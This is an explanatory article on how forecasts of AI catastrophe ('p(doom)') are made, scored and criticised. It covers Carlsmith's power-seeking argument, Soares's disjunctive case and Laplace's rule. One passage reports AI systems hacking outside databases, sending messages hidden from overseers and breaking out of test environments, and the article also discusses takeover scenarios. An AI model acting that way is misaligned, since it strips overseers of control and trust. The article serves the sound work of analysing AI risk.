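# Predicting AI Catastrophe: How Speculative Long-Range Forecasts Persuade, How They Are Tested, and How Earlier Ones Fared

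## What is being predicted and why it is hard to check

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of how likely it is that artificial intelligence will kill everyone, kill a large share of the world's population, or permanently take the future out of human hands. Researchers have traded such numbers for years under the name p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Much of the public first met them in September 2026, after a post on X by Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.)

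People who predict AI catastrophe worry that companies will build systems more capable than people, and that these systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend. If such a system were capable enough, it could resist correction, and people might then be unable to stop it.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement in which it classed extinction caused by AI with pandemics and nuclear war and called for preventing it to be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many academics. The statement gave no probability or date, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

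### What Hubinger said

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that night, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the core of his post. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to have one.

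The "we" covers only the claim that AI *could* kill everyone. The estimate of "greater than" 10% is Hubinger's own. He said that the risk from current models was low. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that his concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how people would die.

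Coxon's post had drawn over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Forlini thought the warning was worth having but complained that it was vague and offered no proof and nothing a regulator could act on. Hubinger's reply was criticized more harshly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took it for a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the rhetoric "deranged" and doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. Others backed the warning, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.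 He had long expected a gradual and safe course but now saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

On the marketing charge, Gizmodo's *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic safety researcher, who insisted that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, so it is hard to argue that he has a commercial motive. Hubinger still works there. Knowing a forecaster's motive is little help in judging whether 10% is too high or too low.

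### Different outcomes and different dates

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society, as Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out. Three outcomes need separate names:

- *Extinction* means that every human dies.
- *Existential catastrophe* means extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.
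- *Global catastrophe* means that at least 10% of the people alive die within a few years. Today that would be more than 800 million people.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe. Existential and global catastrophes overlap, but neither category contains the other. If a pandemic killed 15% of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent takeover by machines that left most people alive would be existential without being a global catastrophe. A person could therefore consistently give either one the higher probability.

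Discussions of extinction often cite a figure of 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An interviewer asked for his p(doom) at an event in Washington in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said that he hated the term, then answered, "There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." He put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75%. He didn't specify an outcome or a date. He was evidently speaking loosely, since the two figures add up to 100% and leave no room for a middling future.

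The Axios report explained p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", and later retellings made Amodei's answer more severe to match the question. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster", and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* described it as "AI dooming us all". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and listed Amodei at 10–25%. He may well put the chance of extinction in that range, but his 2025 answer doesn't show that he does.

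Hubinger's own estimates are easy to misread in a similar way. Gizmodo reports that he had earlier put existential risk from AI at around 80%, compared with "greater than 10%" in 2026. The 80% was for existential catastrophe with no deadline, and in the same online exchange he put about four fifths of that risk in outcomes that people survive, which leaves roughly 16% for extinction. The 2026 figure is for extinction within ten years. He could hold both estimates at once, so the lower figure is not evidence that he became less worried.

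The table lists some quoted figures. Geoffrey Hinton is a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks. The last row comes from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts, as Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
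| Hubinger, earlier | about 80% | existential catastrophe | no date given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date given |
| Hinton, as reported by Axios | 10–20% | human extinction | no date given |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | under 5% | AI kills a tenth of the world's population | 2050 |

A forecast's date can be misquoted as easily as its outcome. Shendruk's critique gives Hubinger's claim as a 10% chance "by 2030", but Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, so his own number for 2030 is presumably lower than that, which means the misquotation at least doubles it.

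### How forecasters keep score

All of these figures are *credences*, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, stated as probabilities. The informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is p(doom). Shendruk objects that such a number is "a hunch with a percent sign", not based on any measurement. That description is fair, and Hinton agrees with much of it. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN that people who give these probabilities are offering their "gut feeling". Some hunches are still better than others, and for ordinary questions there is a way to check how good they are.

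A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares a new case to, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. A forecaster estimating the chance that a restaurant will close within a year might start with the share of similar restaurants that did, then adjust for what is special about this one.

Then the forecaster waits. Once the outcome is known, the forecast becomes a *resolved question* and anyone can score it. The commonest score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

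Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 90% scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 did worse than someone who always answered 50%.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for giving accurate probabilities. If an event's real chance is *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the average score over many such events is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. Exaggeration for effect and false modesty therefore both worsen a forecaster's score in the long run.

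*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls events 10% likely, about one in ten of them occurs. Calibration can therefore be judged only over many forecasts, not from a single one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments based on this kind of scoring, which identified *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

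### Five obstacles

An AI-caused extinction has no precedent, so it has no base rate of its own. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk contrasts this with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of aviation data. Forecasters can still use a wider reference class, or break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each, as Carlsmith (2022) did with the premises of an argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The estimates for the steps haven't been checked against outcomes either, but critics can see which ones to dispute.

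The horizon is also long. According to Harford, Tetlock dealt with vague punditry by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Hubinger's deadline is 2036, and other forecasts run to 2050 or 2100. Long before then, governments and companies will have made the decisions these forecasts were supposed to inform. Forecasters also can't build a calibration record if they get only one answer every ten years or more. The superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and their accuracy may or may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead.

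Nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Hubinger puts the chance at 10%, and a sceptic might put it at 1%. If AI killed everyone, Hubinger's squared error would be 0.81 and the sceptic's 0.98, so Hubinger would have done modestly better, but no one could record it. If humanity survives, Hubinger's error is 0.01 and the sceptic's is 0.0001, and a forecast of 0% would do better than both. Survivors will always find that the lower forecast scored better, however good the reasons for the higher one were. Any collection of extinction forecasts that people are still around to review will therefore contain only failures, whether the forecasters reasoned badly or well. This applies to the religious predictions Shendruk mentions, which have been made for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Forecasts of global catastrophe don't have this problem, because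 up to nine tenths of humanity would remain to check them.

A warning may prevent the thing it warns of. Within days of Hubinger's post, the British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and Anthropic said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. If such measures are adopted and no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2036, survival alone won't show whether the measures worked or the danger was imaginary. A forecaster can reduce this ambiguity by stating what the estimate assumes, for instance that no new rules come in, but Hubinger's post did not do so. Warnings could also make the danger worse. Gizmodo argues that company leaders use talk of doom to justify building the technology themselves, as the only people careful enough to do it. If so, the warnings may speed up the race to build it.

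Finally, a single outcome can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, the first had given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%, so it is little evidence against either forecast. Humanity has only one case, but with many similar cases we could better judge between the two. For example, the chance of 22 in a row without a catastrophe would be about 80% if the true risk each time were 1%, and about 10% if it were 10%.

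Low estimates are hard to check for the same reasons as high ones. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he takes the risk of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure seriously. He could be right, but his estimate is also a degree of belief about an unprecedented event, and human survival in 2036 would no more confirm it than refute Hubinger's. Shendruk's complaint that there is no data to put into the equations also applies to a confident "almost zero". The lack of data is a reason to doubt precise estimates at either end, but it doesn't show which end is nearer the truth.

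Forecasting smaller disasters partly avoids the difficulty of checking predictions of catastrophe. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook also forecasts AI disasters that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people. Harford sees an advantage in this because people can observe such losses and might learn something from them about larger ones. How much they can learn depends on how the large disaster would come about. The rate of small disasters is informative if catastrophe would grow out of the kinds of accidents and misuse already seen. But Hubinger fears a system that does not exist yet, and a forecaster with a good record on the failures of today's models could still know little about that system.

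## From premises to a probability

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk from AI step by step is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith released in April 2021 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He multiplied his probabilities for six premises and got about 5% for existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%, though he considers all these numbers tentative.

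### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or business strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. He worries that a capable planner with a faulty goal would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

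Every probability after the first is a *conditional probability*, the probability that one thing is true if another is. The 40% for the third premise, for example, is its probability if the first two are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
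| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

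The 65% at the top is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to replace it with theirs. His main doubt about the second premise was that planning agents might be unnecessary, because collections of specialized tools could do the work.

Under the third premise, a safe system may be possible to build, but it is much harder to build than one that looks good enough to release and would seek power once in use. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult, since training rewards measurable behavior and gives developers no direct control over a system's goals. But he thought that penalizing visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many of the unsafe systems.

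The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 65%, and much of the remaining 35% reflects the chance that people would respond in time to the smaller failures he expected to come first. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because even a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

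When he tried low and high numbers for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had doubts about the argument as a whole, because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and because he mostly discussed it with friends and colleagues who were already worried.

### The premises since 2021

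Carlsmith's 2022 note puts the total above 10% but gives no new numbers for the premises. Even if the first two premises were certain, the product would be only 9.9% with the other four unchanged. He must therefore have raised at least one of those four or counted routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, for which he had already been inclined to add a percentage point or two.

Those first two premises look much more likely now than they did in 2021. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2026) points to rapid improvement in AI agents and to AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He raised his probability that human-level AI is coming soon from 85% to 95%. The spread of agents also removes most of Carlsmith's doubt about whether anyone would want them. If the first two premises were each given 95% and the rest stayed the same, Carlsmith's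 product would be 8.9%.

The third premise has probably become somewhat more likely too, though the evidence for this is easier to dispute. Robins reports that AI systems have hacked into outside databases and exchanged messages designed to be invisible to human overseers, while admitting that such acts were wrong. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have conceded they can't stop their models from breaking out of test environments. But people did discover these failures, which is part of what Carlsmith hoped would happen.

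The evidence on the fourth and fifth premises is mixed. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, and that they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown to do so. Robins put the chance that people would catch and stop a misaligned AI at 30%, up from 20%, because alarming but limited incidents had drawn quick attention from companies and officials.

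Carlsmith had warned against relying on such incidents, because a company may correct the behavior it caught without correcting the goal behind it. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will notice, so incidents could become rarer while the danger grows. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises, separately lists a related precondition, that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. The sixth premise is mostly a judgment about what would be lost, and events since 2021 have barely affected it.

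### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, distrusts this way of estimating a probability. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky criticized the estimate in *The multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the six. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets had it at 74%.

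Yudkowsky thinks that people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes. First, they fail to condition on the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages must be stronger than Silver had believed, but it is hard to revise an opinion that far after a surprise one has only imagined. Second, they treat a stage as required when the event could happen without it. Third, they avoid extreme numbers. The market's 74% works out to something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and a forecaster who gave 90% in advance would have sounded rash. Anyone who gives every stage a moderate probability can make any event look improbable by adding stages.

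He gave as an "egregious example" the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because none seemed nearly as likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the approach, and evidence of whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems a fair request, since Silver's miss is only one case and so is little evidence about the method.

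The multiplication itself is beyond dispute. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If a staged estimate is wrong, either an input is wrong or the conclusion can come true without all the stages. Carlsmith accepts that his conclusion could come true without all of his. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for instance, without a strong incentive, so he describes his estimate as a lower bound. This bias doesn't show that it is better to forecast the conclusion directly or from very few premises, because, as Carlsmith also points out, a person who does that may overlook how many things have to happen.

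He did try a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Halving the number of premises did not raise his answer, although he concedes that the test is weak because he was used to thinking in six.

### When the stages are correlated

Failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages can change the result a great deal. Suppose an argument has five stages and a forecaster gives each one 50%. If the stages are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

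Now suppose there are two kinds of possible world, and the forecaster thinks them equally likely. In one kind every stage has a 90% chance, perhaps because alignment is hard and governments are slow. In the other kind every stage has a 10% chance. Each stage taken alone still comes out at 50%, but the chance of all five is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295,

or about 30%. That is more than nine times the answer for independent stages.

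Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the same result if the forecaster conditions each one on the earlier stages having happened. Once the first stage has happened, the odds are nine to one that this is the dangerous kind of world, so the second stage has a probability of 82%. The third has 89%, and the last two have about 90% each. Multiplied together with the first stage's 50%, these give 30%. A forecaster who enters 50% for all five stages is using the correct formula but has not updated the later probabilities.

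It is hard to say how much this affects Carlsmith's 5%. He did condition his estimates on the earlier premises, and he writes that the chance of serious failures "goes up a lot" once the second and third premises hold. He may still have conditioned too little. If AI abilities grow in sudden jumps, for example, alignment is harder to get right and people have less time to correct a failure, so the fifth premise is more likely to be true if the third is. A reader who raised the fourth and fifth premises to 80% and 60% for this reason would get 9.5%.

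### Many routes to ruin

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, lists what has to go right for humanity to survive once people can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). "Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes is enough to lead to ruin. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only misaligned AI and not deliberate misuse.

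His requirements fall into three groups:

- *The state of the world.* There has to be some way of using an early AGI to prevent disaster, and a leading organization has to know of it and have time to carry it out.
- *Technical alignment.* Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- *The organization.* Its staff have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

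If survival depends on meeting five such requirements, each independent and 50% likely to be met, the chance of survival is 3% and the chance of ruin is 97%. This is the earlier calculation with survival in place of catastrophe, and correlation changes the result just as much. In the version with two kinds of world, the chance of survival rises to about 30% and the chance of ruin falls to about 70%.

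Soares raises this objection himself. He agrees that the requirements are correlated, and that a longer list can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's general competence. But he rates that competence very low, citing the US government's handling of COVID-19. He also grants that some items can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution would make coordination less important. So his 90% depends much more on his judgment of how capable people and institutions are than on the number of requirements. A reader who thinks better of them can accept the entire list and still reach a much lower figure.

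A commenter called titotal noticed that the list left out one assumption, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares had apparently taken this as nearly certain, whereas Carlsmith gave a similar step 40%. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, answered that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and should be easy to surpass. As a hint of how easy, he noted that only a year passed between a program's first win against a professional Go player and a professional's last win against the best program. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could have several advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough for it to pull ahead quickly. These are arguments that AI could become much more capable than people. They give less reason to expect the first dangerous system to win, because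 its opponents would have computers, armies and other AI systems.

Listing routes to disaster can inflate an estimate, just as listing stages can deflate one. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that the probabilities of mutually exclusive routes add up, so small overestimates do too. Suppose there are ten such routes, each with a true chance of 1%, for a total of 10%. Someone uncomfortable with going below 5% for any route will get 50%. The same discomfort distorts a chain of stages in the other direction. Ten stages that each have a true chance of 95% give 60%, but someone unwilling to go above 80% for any stage will get 11%. Inflation from listing routes is harder to catch because people rarely add up the probabilities explicitly. They say that the case is disjunctive, and listeners conclude that the total must be large.

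### Averaging uncertain inputs

People who agree on the stages may still disagree about the inputs by a factor of ten or more, and then the choice of average matters. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates generated a large set of synthetic forecasts to represent this disagreement and used the geometric mean to arrive at a headline risk of 1.6%. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

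A forecaster might consider two models equally likely to be right, one giving a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. The geometric mean is √(0.10 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 1%.

If the two models are equally likely to be true, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. In 2,000 imagined worlds, with each model true in half, catastrophe happens in about 100 of the first model's thousand and one of the second's. That makes 101 out of 2,000, or about 5%, and anyone placing a bet or deciding how much to spend on prevention should use this figure. The geometric mean, 1%, is the midpoint of the estimates on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. It is a reasonable description of a typical estimate, but it can't be used as a probability because the results for catastrophe and survival don't add up to 100%. The models put survival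 at 90% and 99.9%, whose geometric mean is 94.8%, so the total is only about 96%.

In Bates's results, about a third of the possible worlds had a risk below 1%, and 7.6% of them had a risk above 35%. That second group alone adds at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the arithmetic mean, so the overall probability implied by his inputs is higher than 1.6%. He accepted that people could dispute whether 1.6% gave fair betting odds, and he preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. That can be true even if the overall probability is far above 3%, just as most people in a town can earn less than its average income.

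The geometric mean is easier to justify when the two figures are noisy guesses at a single quantity than when they reflect rival accounts of how the world works. Pooling several forecasters' opinions may be closer to the first case. Robins had to choose how to average his own stage-by-stage figure of 42.2% with the median superforecaster's 0.88%. The superforecasters' figure was for a global catastrophe by 2050, so the two don't quite measure the same thing. He gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight, took an ordinary weighted average and got 17.4%. He called the weight largely arbitrary and noted that he could have averaged logarithmically. With the same weights, that would have given about 4%.

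In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that analysts express uncertainty in other ways as well as giving the usual single probability. When estimates are this far apart, the spread is more informative than either mean. Neither the spread nor the means account for model error, the chance that the calculation behind an estimate is wrong.

### A five-stage estimate and a reply

Most of these problems came up in an exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares contend that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thought the book relied too much on analogies, and in his review he listed five ways in which humanity might escape. Each assumes that the ones before it have failed:

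- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- More sophisticated alignment methods work (70%).
- Near misses frighten people into shutting the AI down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He considers even 2.6% an insane risk. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. If Trump had won the first three stages, he argued, he would very likely have won the rest, whereas better alignment methods could still succeed after ordinary training had failed.

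Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. His best point is that the blogger double-counted reinforcement learning. The blogger listed using it to steer an AI's drives as a reason for optimism at the third stage, but anyone who reaches that stage has already assumed that such training did not work. Harms would merge the second and third stages, which together imply a 91% chance that alignment succeeds one way or another, a much bolder claim than 70%. If the blogger had answered a single question about alignment with 70%, his total would have been 8.6%.

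Harms also attacks the 60% for near misses. For a near miss to prevent catastrophe, the AI has to do something frightening, people have to notice, they have to join forces against it, they have to win, and then they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, he points out, the chance of all five is about one in three. Using that figure in place of 60% gives a total of 4.4%. A sceptic could accuse Harms of the same fallacy, since he is now listing stages himself, and a government that had just fought off a rogue AI would need little persuading to ban the technology. Harms acknowledges that dividing a forecast into parts can also exaggerate danger. He notes that someone who thought 99% was a modest estimate of the chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year would end up with a 63% chance of doom over a century.

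Harms says the five stages leave out some routes to catastrophe, including a single rogue system among many safe ones and a gradual loss of human influence through economic competition. He also mentions deliberate misuse, which the blogger had estimated separately at 8%. Harms would prefer two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might still turn out fine. He considers anyone who puts doom below 5%, given that someone builds it, overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's numbers imply 2.9%. A two-stage version prevents double counting, but it combines every disagreement about alignment, warnings and military strength in one number. Carlsmith's complaint about very short arguments also applies to it.

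Much of the dispute is about AI rather than arithmetic. The blogger finds current models friendly and expects similar training to keep working. Harms thinks they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. Changing only the two alignment figures, from 70% to 30% each, raises the total from 2.6% to 14%.

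## Base rates for an event that has never happened

Carlsmith, Soares and Bentham's Bulldog started from how AI systems might behave. A forecaster can instead start from a base rate. This works well for restaurants because people roughly agree on what counts as a similar restaurant, but they don't agree on what AI is similar to.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. The crowd included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. The chance that Alfred, a Canadian Boy Scout, got in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the scouts.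 The class that fits him best, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred, so there is no base rate for it.

The numbers show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would be eleven people if the groups didn't overlap. Only ten people paid, so someone must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. A little reasoning about how the facts fit together worked better than any of the three base rates. People who distrust base rates for AI hope to reason in a similar way, although their premises are much less secure than a headcount.

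The problem shrinks for anyone who makes thousands of predictions. Roth and Tolbert explain that if two hospital models often disagree about which patients will be readmitted, the hospital can check what happened to the patients they disagreed about, and at least one model will turn out to be wrong about that group. This doesn't help with an AI catastrophe, which would be a single case.

### What to compare AI with

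*Past technologies* are the most reassuring class. People have invented many, including some that terrified their contemporaries, and none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low probability that AI will. But people worry about AI systems that would pursue goals and resist correction, which steam engines and vaccines don't do. A forecaster who puts AI in this class has already assumed that this difference doesn't matter much.

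*Failed predictions of doom* also suggest a low base rate, but they are weak evidence about the danger itself, because anyone alive to check such a prediction will find that it failed. They are better evidence that people can become convinced of a coming catastrophe on poor grounds, which is a reason to examine the grounds for any new prediction.

*Industrial accidents* happen regularly despite serious efforts to prevent them, so this class makes some AI disasters look very likely. It gives little support to forecasts of extinction, because even the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, one of the worst industrial accidents, killed thousands of people rather than millions. The class also doesn't account for the possibility that an AI might resist attempts to stop it.

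Forecasters also can't safely extend a trend from small disasters to very large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal tried this with a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to all of humanity gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. He advises readers not to take the figure seriously. The death tolls in the data span three powers of ten, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line on his graph curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

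*More capable species meeting less capable ones* is the reference class that worries people most. Several other human species once shared the planet with ours, and our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. Humans have also harmed other animals. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) cites the familiar claim that species now die out 100 to 1,000 times faster than before humans, and argues that the usual figure for the earlier rate, one extinction per million species per year, is too high.

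Even this class, taken literally, doesn't make extinction likely soon. A thousand times one in a million is 0.1% a year, or about 7% between now and 2100. A hundred times one in a million is 0.01% a year, or about 0.7% over the same period. But those figures are for an average species, and most species don't compete with people for anything important. If the right comparison is with the other human species, all of which are extinct, the figure is far higher. The reference class problem therefore also arises within this class. It is also doubtful that AI belongs in the class at all, since humans didn't design their rivals, train them or decide when to release them.

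### Laplace's rule

An event that has never happened has an observed frequency of zero, but few people would conclude that it is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out another way to estimate its probability. Suppose the event has some fixed chance of happening each year, and that before seeing any evidence a forecaster considers every value of that chance, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. After *n* years without the event, the probability that it happens next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

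Every quiet year lengthens the record and makes the next one a little more likely. The probability of *m* quiet years in a row is therefore

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is whatever remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons for about 81 years, and 2100 is 74 years away. The rule gives 74/(81 + 74 + 1), or roughly 47%, for at least one nuclear attack by then. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule gives 74/(200,000 + 74 + 1), or roughly 0.04%, for extinction by 2100.

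Neither number is absurd, but the rule can easily give unreasonable results. Humanity has also gone 81 years without dying out in a nuclear war, so the rule gives 47% for that too. Extinction in a nuclear war requires an attack and much more, so the two probabilities can't sensibly be equal. The result also depends on the starting date. The 81 years begin just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If 1945 is included as a year in which the event happened, the same method gives about 72% for another attack by 2100.

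For AI, there is no good way to choose the starting date, and the choice greatly changes the estimate. If we count from the founding of the field in 1956, humanity has survived 70 years of AI, which gives a 51% chance of extinction by AI before 2100. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, humanity has survived four years, which gives 94%. The same calculation would give 94% for any four-year-old invention, however harmless.

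The problem is the assumption that every rate is equally likely at the outset. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the rule gives the event a 50% chance in the first period, and so usually overestimates the chance of things that have never happened. It recommends choosing a lower first-period probability from common sense or reference classes. If the chance of AI killing everyone in its first year is set at one in a thousand instead of one in two, the 94% falls to about 7%. At one in a million, it falls below 0.01%. Four years of experience hardly change any of these answers, which depend almost entirely on the starting assumption. Choosing that assumption means choosing a reference class, which the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

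*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects a different fault in the naive rule, whose answer depends on whether the record is divided into years or days. The correction makes little difference for a record as long as 81 years.

Forecasters who know something about the cause have even less reason to treat all rates as equally likely. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Assuming the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, he got odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise tomorrow. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that anyone who understands how the solar system works has much better grounds for confidence than a count of past sunrises.

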